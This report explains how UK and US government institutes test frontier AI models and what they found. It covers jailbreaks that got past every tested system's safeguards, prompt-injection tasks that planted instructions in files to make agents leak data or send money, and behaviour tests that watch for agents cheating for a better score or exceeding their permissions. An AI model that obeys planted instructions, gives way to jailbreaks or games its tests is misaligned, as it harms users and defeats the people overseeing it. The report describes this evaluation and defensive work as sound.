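# What government safety institutes have found when testing frontier AI models

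## Who tests frontier models for governments, and what does a test involve?

Since late 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test the most capable artificial intelligence models, known as frontier models, often before the public can use them. Most of these models are large language models, which are trained on very large amounts of text and other data and can answer questions, write software and work through long tasks on a computer. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The institutes' staff look for abilities and failures that could cause serious harm, such as giving useful advice on a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided.

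Most of the public findings come from two bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Australia also has an institute, and such bodies share methods through an international network, as the British science and technology department (DSIT) noted in *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

### The two institutes

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to give governments first-hand evidence about frontier systems. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that the new name fitted what most people would expect of such a body, and added that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech. By October 2025 the institute had tested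 over 30 models, according to the minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to a parliamentary question.

The institute's tests seem to have changed little since it was renamed. Before the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed its priorities as chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems, and the strength of developers' protections. Ten months after the renaming, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government's summary of the institute's results, led with cyber, biology, chemistry and those same protections. "Security" still covered more than human attackers. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about the institute, Kyle cited a warning that risks might come from the models themselves. The government has since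 abolished the department that housed the institute. Narayan, now the AI minister, appears to work from the Cabinet Office and a new business, innovation, science and trade department, judging by the address on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's letter to him, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

The American institute also began in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. It was set up under an executive order from President Biden, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards. In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI. He complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", according to the Investing News Network's article *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

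CAISI's mandate changed along with its name. Its tasks are to help companies develop voluntary security standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities relevant to national security, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. It also examines foreign systems for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and other covert malicious behaviour, and is tasked with guarding against what the administration regards as overreach by foreign regulators. Testing of American models continued after the change. NIST describes the institute as "re-established", and its website lists the joint British and American tests from before the renaming alongside later evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

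In late September 2026, Trump ordered federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", TechRadar reported in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. By October, news reports were calling the institute by a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

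### What the developers have agreed to

Neither institute approves or blocks a release. Both see unreleased models because the developers let them.

The first American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) dates CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to 5 May 2026.

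Most of what is publicly known about the terms comes from CAISI's own announcement of the May agreements. The agreements allow evaluation before a model is publicly available, assessment after release, and other research. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part, and testing may happen in classified settings. The agreements also provide for information sharing aimed at "driving voluntary product improvements". The announcement mentions no stronger consequence of testing, no test that a model must pass, and no duty on a company to wait for a result.

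A second American route opened a month later, when an executive order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *PROMOTING ADVANCED ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE INNOVATION AND SECURITY*, directed officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber abilities. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which can happen well before public release. The director of the National Security Agency, not CAISI, decides which models qualify, though CAISI plays a part in the framework, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The administration finished the framework by the start of August and has kept it confidential, according to CBS News's *White House framework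 for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Less is public about the British arrangements. UK AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), and the government calls them voluntary. The government does not routinely disclose which models are being tested. When an MP asked which companies had supplied their latest models, Narayan (2026), in another answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give a "running commentary". Ministers sometimes volunteer the information, as in June 2026, when one told the House of Lords that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

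Developers can withhold models from voluntary testing, as happened that September. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not supply Mythos 5.1, though UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would again see the leading models before release, as NDTV Profit reported in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

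Governments have other ways to restrict a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic. Financial Express's *Who is Arvind Raman?* attributed them to a dispute involving the company's models and the Pentagon, not to a test result. There is some support for giving the institutes a stronger role. OpenAI, whose models they test, has called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

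### A test from start to finish

The fullest public description of the procedure is UK AISI's *Early lessons*, which the institute wrote around the end of its first year. Parts of it describe a pilot or what the institute hoped to do. The details have no doubt changed since then, but the order of the work is probably the same.

A test starts before the evaluators have the model. They look for systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using the amount of computation that went into training as a rough guide, since more computation tends to produce a more capable model. The AI Security Institute admits that this can miss other systems that pose a risk. The evaluators then write down their tasks, scoring rules, points of comparison and even the kind of headline statement they expect to make, and colleagues review the plan. Scientists call this preregistration, and usually do it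 to stop researchers from choosing a convenient analysis once they have seen the data. Here it also spares the evaluators from designing an experiment when the model's release may be imminent.

Next, the developer supplies the model. Before release, this is often a checkpoint, a version saved during development, which may differ from the one the company eventually sells. UK AISI has considered doing most of its testing on early "proxy" versions to gain more time. In its view, it was an open scientific question how similar a proxy must be to the final product.

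Evaluators may also need a non-public version of a model. Commercial models come with safeguards, the measures a developer uses to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are refusals that the developer trains into the model, and others are separate filters that check what users send and what the model returns. If a model refuses a question about a pathogen, the evaluator can't tell whether it could have answered. UK AISI therefore wants a "helpful-only" version alongside the public one, the power to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to give the model extra training. Its agreements are not known to include these. In the US, CAISI reports that developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

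Evaluators choose tasks based on how they think harm would come about. If they are worried about a novice with bad intentions, the prompts should read like a novice's, and UK AISI suggests taking them from recordings of real inexperienced users. The cheapest tasks are sets of questions. Others test the model as an agent, which means connecting it to tools and having it carry out a task over many steps. A common format, borrowed from hacking competitions, is "capture the flag", in which the agent must find a piece of text hidden on a target computer, so success is easy to check. Specialists also probe the model themselves in a more open-ended way, which is called red-teaming. The most expensive method is a human uplift study, in which people attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help, and evaluators compare them with people who have only existing tools such as internet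 search.

Evaluators then try to bring out the most a model can do, which is called elicitation. They rewrite prompts, adjust settings, give the model extra training, or build software around it that lets it browse the web, manage files or reconsider its own output. With too little elicitation, a capable model looks weak, and UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user might. If evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks that they later score, the result overstates the model's ability, so the institute keeps separate tasks for tuning and for scoring. With that precaution, a score is best read as a lower bound, because somebody with more time and money might get more out of the same model.

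Scoring is simple when the model has to find a flag, but harder when it has to write an essay on laboratory technique. For open-ended answers, experts write a marking scheme, a second language model applies it, and the evaluators check its marks against those of human experts. They may give partial credit for unfinished solutions to measure how close a model is to a dangerous ability it does not yet have.

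A language model can also succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so evaluators repeat runs and report a success rate. With few runs, that rate is very uncertain. Five successes in ten attempts is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. Even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can easily retry. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

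How far the evaluators go depends on what they find. UK AISI's pilot had three tiers:

| Tier | Work | When it runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | First | A few days of testing; 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| Standard | Elicitation by hand, new attacks, some expert red-teaming | If light tests suggest a relevant gain in ability | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes human uplift studies | If there is a large jump or a concerning result | Several weeks |

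The scheme saves effort, but the AI Security Institute itself has pointed out that if the light tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody runs the heavier ones. Running the three tiers one after another would also take more than a month, longer than the 30 days in the American order. The comparison is loose, because that order covers only cyber abilities and other agencies lead the work, but testers are still most likely to run out of time on the models that most need a thorough test.

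The institute gives its findings to the developer first, ideally early enough for the developer to act on them before release. If the evaluators found a way round a filter, the company can try to block it. The institute wants guarantees that the company will not log its tests, and it prefers not to reveal its full method, presumably because a developer that knew the questions could, even by accident, train a model to pass them. The findings may then be published, either in a report by the institute or as a summary in the developer's system card, the document released with a model that reports the developer's own tests and those done by outsiders.

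### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

The word "test" covers three kinds of measurement, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone competent tries to get the most out of it. The result is typically a success rate or a comparison with human experts. For example, DSIT reported in December 2025 that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier.

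A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get a model to give help that its developer means to withhold. Evaluators look for a jailbreak, an input or technique that gets past the model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests instead of just one, which makes it much more useful to an attacker. Evaluators often record how long specialists needed to find one.

Tests of behaviour examine what a model does when nobody asks it to misbehave. An evaluator might give an agent an ordinary programming job and watch whether it stays within its permissions or cheats to get a better score. The final answer may be the least informative part of such a test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A check of the booking could show success even though the agent made a serious mistake on the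 way, and only a record of every step would expose it. UK AISI's early list of priorities had no separate heading for this kind of conduct. Its work on autonomous systems was about capability, specifically whether a model *could* act in ways that limit human oversight.

When a model refuses to explain how to make a toxin, testers learn about its safeguards. If a version without safeguards then explains it correctly, they learn that the model has the capability, but not that an ordinary customer could get the same answer. Neither result shows what the model would do as an agent left unsupervised overnight with access to a company's files.

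Safeguard results need particularly careful interpretation when a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters (the numbers produced by training that determine its output). People who download them can run the model without the developer's filters and train it to stop refusing requests. A high score for refusing harmful requests therefore applies to the model as released, and those refusals offer little protection against someone willing to alter it.

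### Before release and after it

A pre-deployment test takes place before the developer releases a model to the public, so it is the only kind that can lead to a fix before the public is exposed to a problem. It requires the developer's consent, and the evaluators work to the company's timetable, perhaps on a checkpoint that differs from the product. After release, they can test what people actually use, with less time pressure. They don't need permission to test an open-weight model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026, because anyone can download it. UK AISI also uses tests of public models as a baseline for judging new ones. Results can go out of date, because a developer may add web search to a model or an outsider may discover a new way around its safeguards.

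A model's release can happen in stages. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as available only to a set of American organisations, so a model can be in use while most of the world, including a government's testers, has no access to it.

The published record mixes tests from before and after release. CAISI does not break down its total of more than 40 evaluations as of May 2026 by stage, and Narayan gives the figure of over 30 models after saying that UK AISI tests at both stages. The trends that the British government published in December 2025, which draw on two years of testing, also mix the two. A figure from any of these sources may describe a danger that the developer dealt with before release, or one that evaluators found when millions of people were already using the model.

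## What did the joint tests by several institutes find?

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested two models before release and published a long technical report on each. Such full reports became rarer afterwards, though the two institutes have since jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. The 2024 scores are now out of date, but the reports are detailed enough for readers to follow how the institutes arrived at each figure.

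US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, published the first report on 19 November 2024. It covers Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out on 22 October, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The second report, also by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), came out on 18 December and covers OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both companies received initial findings before release, but the public got the results four weeks after release for Sonnet and about two weeks after for o1.

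The word "joint" is a slight overstatement, because each institute ran its own tests on its own choice of tasks. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quoted the description "separate but complementary tests". The institutes shared a basic agent design. Software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of everything done so far. The model proposes an action, the software carries it out on an isolated computer and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model finishes or runs out of steps. Staff tuned this set-up on separate practice tasks before the tests.

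### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The institutes compared the new Sonnet with three models already public: the June 2024 version of Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and o1-preview, a forerunner of o1. They tuned their agents mainly for the two Sonnets. This made the institutes less likely to miss a jump in dangerous ability, but it also favored those models in the comparison, so a small lead for the new Sonnet is weak evidence that it is more capable.

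CAISI tested hacking with Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from professional-level competitions. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per attempt. The new Sonnet solved 32.5% of the challenges at least once (Pass@10), against 35% for the best reference model, a difference of one challenge. No model solved any challenge that had taken the first successful human team longer than 75 minutes.

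UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and had experts grade the skill each one demands. Within ten attempts, the new Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 tasks at "technical non-expert" level (for example, a software engineer who knows little about security), while the old Sonnet solved 82%. On the 14 tasks for an apprentice, someone with one to three years in the profession, the new Sonnet solved five (36%) and the old Sonnet four (29%). Testers then helped the model with tasks it had failed alone. One task was to get administrator access by tampering with a website's cookies. The testers supplied the right strategy and a skeleton of the code, but the model still couldn't write a working attack.

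CAISI tested software and AI development with nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to improve a machine-learning model. On a scale where 0% is the starting point and 100% is the best human result, the new Sonnet averaged 57% and the old one 46%, with standard errors of 7 and 5 points (roughly how far each average would typically shift with a different sample of similar tasks). CAISI did not consider the difference statistically significant. UK AISI found the new model slightly ahead in software engineering and further ahead in general reasoning, meaning tasks such as finding information on the web.

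CAISI's biology test came from LAB-Bench, a public multiple-choice benchmark on practical laboratory research. The new Sonnet did clearly worse than PhD-level experts at planning cloning procedures, troubleshooting protocols and reading figures. It did about as well as the experts at reading tables and slightly better at questions about DNA and protein sequences, though it needed sequence-handling software to do better. CAISI pointed out that none of this tests knowledge of weapons. UK AISI also looked at biology but withheld its findings.

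The clearest result was that jailbreaks often got past the model's safeguards. When CAISI's testers asked directly for help with crimes, cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, 98% of the answers got the lowest score for helpfulness. With each of four jailbreaks, all based on publicly known techniques, at least half of the answers scored 4 or 5 out of 5. UK AISI reused, unchanged, a jailbreak it had developed for the old Sonnet. The new model complied with 77.8% of harmful requests from a public test set on a single attempt, and with 97.8% in at least one of five attempts. The jailbreak seemed not to reduce the model's ability, since its accuracy on difficult science questions only fell from 60.6% to 60.1%. A simple template aimed at agents raised compliance with harmful multi-step tasks from 12.9% to 84.4%.

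Of two further public attacks, one worked better on the new model than on its predecessor and the other worked less well, so the new model was not weaker in every case. UK AISI still concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, which it said was consistent with earlier research on other public systems.

Language models did most of the scoring in these safeguard tests, with human checks. CAISI calibrated its grader on 50 answers that staff had scored by hand. In question-and-answer tests, UK AISI's grader recorded whether the model complied, not whether its answer was correct. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models stopped refusing, but weaker evidence that a criminal would have got usable instructions.

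The institutes warned that nothing in the report indicated whether the model was safe or fit to release. The capability scores are lower bounds because the institutes tested a pre-release version for a limited time, with a fairly simple agent, and spent far less on the tasks than human labour would have cost.

### OpenAI's o1

The second report has no safeguard tests. The version of o1 that the institutes received lacked some of the protections planned for the public version and had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors, but they thought a version better suited to tools might score higher. The institutes also added the new Sonnet to the reference models.

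The table gives the main scores from both reports. In each cell, the tested model comes first and the best reference model second.

| Test | Institute | New Sonnet, November | o1, December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, ten attempts | CAISI | 32.5% v 35% | 45% v 35% |
| Non-expert hacking tasks, ten attempts | UK AISI | 90% v 82% | 79% v 90% |
| Apprentice hacking tasks, ten attempts | UK AISI | 36% v 29% | 36% v 46% |
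| MLAgentBench, average score | CAISI | 57% v 46% | 48% v 49% |
| Software engineering, one attempt | UK AISI | 66% v 64% | 50% v 67% |
| General reasoning, one attempt | UK AISI | 47% v 35% | 57% v 58% |

A few of the reported figures are inconsistent. The summary of the o1 report gives the model's apprentice score as 46%, but the detailed results give 36%. The summary of the Sonnet report gives the best reference score on MLAgentBench as 48%, but the report's own results give 46%.

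On Cybench, o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. In biology, it scored below the experts in four of the five categories and about level with them on tables. Two side experiments showed that the format of a test affects scores. When CAISI asked each cloning question 20 times and took the most frequent answer, o1 matched the experts, though on only 33 questions. When CAISI turned 200 multiple-choice sequence questions into open questions, o1 and the other models mostly did worse. Many of o1's wrong answers were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379.

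UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had. CAISI remained unsure what the biology scores meant for real-world risks.

Models have improved a lot since the 2024 tests. On UK AISI's tasks that take an expert an hour or more, o1 succeeded about 12% of the time and the new Sonnet 22%. The British government's figure for hour-long software tasks, from December 2025, is over 40%. The two sets of tasks differ, so this comparison is only a rough guide to how quickly models improved.

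### Why the institutes got different numbers

On hacking tasks, o1 scored 45% to the new Sonnet's 35% in CAISI's tests, but 79% to Sonnet's 90% in UK AISI's. Both institutes allowed ten attempts and gave the agents similar tools on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. The main difference was in the tasks. CAISI used Cybench, a set of challenges from professional-level competitions, while most of UK AISI's challenges were easier. UK AISI also told the model very little, sometimes only the address where the flag was hidden. Much of o1's lead on Cybench came from cryptography puzzles, so the lead would have been smaller on a set with fewer of them.

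Chance may account for much of the rest, so the two institutes probably disagreed about very little. On Cybench, o1 solved every challenge that the new Sonnet did, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, a four-to-nil split in favor of one or the other would still occur about one time in eight. UK AISI's gap of 11 points amounts to about three tasks, if the set was the same size as in November. UK AISI itself considered o1 to be within the margin of error of the best reference models at finding and exploiting weaknesses.

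The number of attempts can matter more than the choice of model. o1 repaired 35% of the faulty Linux servers in UK AISI's harder set when given one attempt at each, and 88% when given ten. The ten-attempt figure is the better guide where retrying is easy.

Even one institute can get different results for the same model. The June version of Sonnet averaged 46% in CAISI's MLAgentBench test in November and 30% in December. Between the two reports, CAISI raised the number of attempts from five to ten, allowed more steps and limited total tool time. The December table also lists eight tasks, down from nine in November. On one task, speeding up a language model, the average fell from 47% to 3%. With so few tasks, a change that large on one of them moves the overall score by several points.

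### The international network's exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science runs exercises that involve more governments, but these are mostly practice in how to test. In its first pilot, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an already public open-weight model, on three public benchmarks. Two of these were so old that models had probably reached the top of the scale. The members knew this and went ahead, according to NIST, because they wanted to learn about joint testing, not to produce new results.

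A second exercise tested models in conversation across several languages. The third tested agents, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues described it in *International Joint Testing Exercise* in January 2026. They list participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK, but not the US. They emphasize method over model scores and replace the models' names with letters, so outsiders can't tell which products did badly. At least some of the models were open-weight and so already public.

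### Fraud and leaks of sensitive information

Singapore led the first strand, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gathered 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks, and translated them from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Kenya added new fraud tasks. The agents worked with simulated tools, so a fraudulent bank transfer moved no real money.

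Some tasks were harmful requests, such as retrieving another person's chat history, and the agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained an instruction to send away private data or money. To pass, the agent had to ignore that instruction and still do the job. The remaining tasks, which concerned only leaks, were harmless but easy to handle carelessly. For example, a user asks the agent to post tweets from a file, and one of them contains a password.

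Seah and colleagues tested two models as agents. Model A, a larger closed-weight model, passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks depending on the language, and 46% on average. Model B, a smaller open-weight model, passed between 14% and 35%, and 23% on average. In the earlier exercise on conversation, the best pass rates were about 99%, and even the worst category had a higher pass rate than the best agent results. The models and tasks differed between the exercises, but Seah and colleagues still thought the gap pointed to a real difficulty in making agents safe.

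These pass rates depend on more than how safely the agents behaved. An agent could fail a task because it refused a harmless request or because it couldn't operate the tools. In English, about 30% of attempts at the harmless tasks failed during execution. An agent could also pass by accident. Some agents copied a planted instruction as if it were ordinary text from the page and didn't treat it as an order, which counted in their favour. A more capable agent might do worse on such a task.

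The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but this held only for Model A. The comparison between languages is weak because each model did each task only once per language. A pass rate of 46% on 156 tasks, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about 38% to 54%. Translation also added errors, for instance when someone translated a name in a task but not in the tool the task relied on.

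The more useful finding may be how often the automated judges disagreed with people. Two other language models judged the agents' work, and people then judged it separately. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, and the other in 23% to 41%. When they disagreed, the models were usually too lenient. In one case, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judge models classed the request as harmless. In others, an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, which human annotators counted as a failure and some judge models as a pass. Any agent test scored by a model without human checks could have errors of this size.

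South Korea and France also ran variations. The Korean institute changed a setting that controls how random a model's output is and found no significant effect on Model A's safety. It also compared larger and smaller versions of the same models. The larger ones generally passed more often, with one exception in the fraud tasks that the institute could not explain. France tried different instructions for the judge, adding a question about whether the tools had worked, so that evaluators could tell a safe agent from an incompetent one.

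### Hacking with the settings changed

UK AISI led the second strand. Together with the EU's AI Office and Australia, it ran two open-weight models, E and F, on CAISI's published version of Cybench and on 79 challenges from a second benchmark, Intercode. Each institute changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score.

The choice of benchmark affected scores far more than anything else tested. On Intercode, Model E solved about 68% of the challenges per attempt and Model F about 57%. On Cybench, they solved about 11% and 8%. In December 2024, o1 had solved 35% of Cybench per attempt, so an older model could be far stronger than the results of a newer test might suggest. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect. Removing one of the agent's main tools didn't either, because the models found alternatives, such as running Python from the command line. Making the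 output more random lowered only Model E's scores.

Doubling the computing budget also brought almost no extra successes, even though Model E had used up its whole allowance of 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench. In the records, Model E repeated a plan that had already failed. Model F tended to give up instead, and did so in about 40% of its failed runs. Both agents were fairly weak, and a stronger model might make better use of the extra budget.

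Repeating the tests was more informative. Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 Intercode challenges, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and Model E had mixed results on 39. A single run would have given a misleading result for many of these. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts but hardly at all after that, which suggests that institutes short of time could stop at about five.

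Faults in the tests caused some of the failures. One task told the agent to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. In another, the agent needed a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach, though a person with an ordinary browser could. Failed Intercode attempts in which a keyword search found signs of such faults made up 40% of all Model F's attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults didn't always cause the failure, since the tasks often had another solution, but the scores probably understate what the models could do. Seah and colleagues advise evaluators to read the records, check that every task can be solved, and consider leaving out tasks where agents repeatedly run into faults.

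## Can the safeguards of every tested model be bypassed?

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tried to jailbreak. This took its testers minutes on some systems and most of a working day on others.

The public evidence starts in May 2024, when UK AISI published its first results for a group of leading models, which it did not name and which were already on the market. It found them highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, which take little skill to use. In the joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet later that year, publicly known techniques also got past the model's refusals.

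In December 2025, UK AISI made a much broader claim in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, writing that it had discovered universal jailbreaks "for every single system we've tested to date".

### What counts as a bypass

UK AISI's testers try to extract answers that break the developer's own policies, so the developer decides what counts as forbidden. When a company has looser rules, fewer answers violate them.

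UK AISI calls a jailbreak universal even if it fails on some malicious requests and works on only one model. The institute also wrote that its jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. That requires more than getting a model to stop refusing, because a jailbreak can also make a model's answers too muddled to be useful. The institute gives no minimum for the range of requests or the success rate, so outsiders can't check how close any one jailbreak was to the cutoff.

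The report focuses on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. UK AISI had studied more than 30 systems by then, but it did not run every kind of test on each one and doesn't say how many systems' safeguards it attacked, so "every system" could mean all of them or considerably fewer. The institute names none of the systems in this finding, which combines tests from before and after release.

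### Ten minutes and seven hours

The same report found that the newer of two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, was much harder to jailbreak. UK AISI recorded how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. The older system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness had not been fixed. The newer one took more than seven hours, and the expert had to develop a new attack.

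Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, which UK AISI rounds to "~40x". If the first search had taken 10 minutes longer, the ratio would have halved to 21. With only one published time per system, luck in either search could have changed the ratio substantially.

The 40-fold figure comes from two systems, and UK AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both. Computer Weekly reported the improvement as one "across multiple model generations", which sounds more like a steady trend than a comparison of two systems. The figure also concerns biological misuse, which the institute calls one of the most heavily defended areas.

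For a skilled and patient attacker, "40 times harder" still means less than a day's work, and most of that work comes at the start. If an attacker spends seven hours finding a universal jailbreak and then uses it for 100 questions, the search averages about four minutes per question. Anyone who gets a copy of the jailbreak can skip the search until the developer blocks it. So the figure doesn't mean that misuse has become 40 times rarer, or that a fortieth as many people could manage it.

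For a novice, though, the ratio may understate the change. Someone with no special skill might find a published weakness with a web search, but UK AISI expects that inventing a new attack would take a novice far longer than seven hours. Many would presumably never manage it. The practical gain is probably that attacks anyone could look up no longer worked on the second system.

A jailbreak is also only one step towards harm. In a note to the same comparison in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI warned that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, since it doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. This is in slight tension with the institute's statement that its jailbreaks preserve accuracy. The two statements are compatible if the institute checked accuracy separately, but any such checks aren't public.

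### Why some systems hold out longer

Even among recent models, safeguards vary widely between developers in how hard they are to bypass. In UK AISI's latest testing at the end of 2025, basic, widely accessible jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others took specialists many hours to bypass. The institute attributes this mainly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing its defences, and to which products it protects with its strongest ones.

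The strength of a model's safeguards also depends on the subject. UK AISI found them much easier to bypass for requests outside biology, even with the same model. This is partly because companies build some defences for only one subject, such as a second model that monitors conversations for signs of weapons work. Developers can also block a topic more firmly when few people have an innocent reason to ask about it. This is truer of biological weapons than of hacking, because people who defend computer networks need to ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Coverage was uneven even within a subject, and models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak.

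UK AISI found only a very weak relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attacks. It used attacks from a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and compared how often they succeeded against each model with the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so a company can't count on its next model being safer just because it is more capable.

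Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Anyone who downloads one can easily remove its safeguards, and the developer can't repair a copy on someone else's computer. CAISI has measured jailbreak and hijacking rates for DeepSeek's open-weight models.

A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. In 2025, UK AISI called the early evidence for this encouraging but uncertain. In October 2026, it reported that filtering had been effective and selective for open-weight models that work with proteins, but that further training could still undo the protection in some cases.

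UK AISI argues that safeguards are useful even if experts can break them all, because they give governments and companies time to prepare, for example by fixing vulnerable software. The cost of building a model with a given ability has tended to fall quickly, so others will eventually produce an unprotected model that can do what today's best ones can. Strong safeguards on the leading products delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. On this view, a safeguard can be worth having even if a specialist can defeat it in an afternoon, as long as most people can't.

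### Has any model held out since?

Neither institute appears to have reported a system whose safeguards withstood testing. The clearest result from 2026 is for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) came out on 23 April, and UK AISI published its evaluation within the next two weeks. According to The Decoder, the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. The jailbreak took six hours to develop.

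OpenAI then updated its protections several times, but because of a configuration problem, UK AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked. The jailbreak is therefore good evidence about the safeguards the institute attacked, but much weaker evidence about the ones customers ended up with.

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes what is probably the same test from the testers' side. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, and his colleagues had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The newspaper also describes an attack on a system it agreed not to name. The system first declined to help, but eventually gave a list of materials and a recipe for making a lethal mixture at home.

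The six hours for GPT-5.5 and the seven hours of 2025 don't show that progress has stopped, because the first figure is for hacking and the second is for biology. UK AISI had usually found safeguards easier to beat for hacking, so six hours may even be an improvement there, but the institute has published no earlier time for hacking requests to compare it with. In February 2026, UK AISI also announced a way to generate universal jailbreaks automatically against the best-defended systems, so hours of human work may become a poorer measure of how strong a defence is.

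The strongest public claim for any recent model's safeguards comes from the model's developer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day Astra's release began, includes a test of the model without the monitors that surround it in the finished product. OpenAI used a fixed set of attack prompts and counted how often each model refused to give unsafe help.

| Subject of the attack prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
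|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Hacking | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

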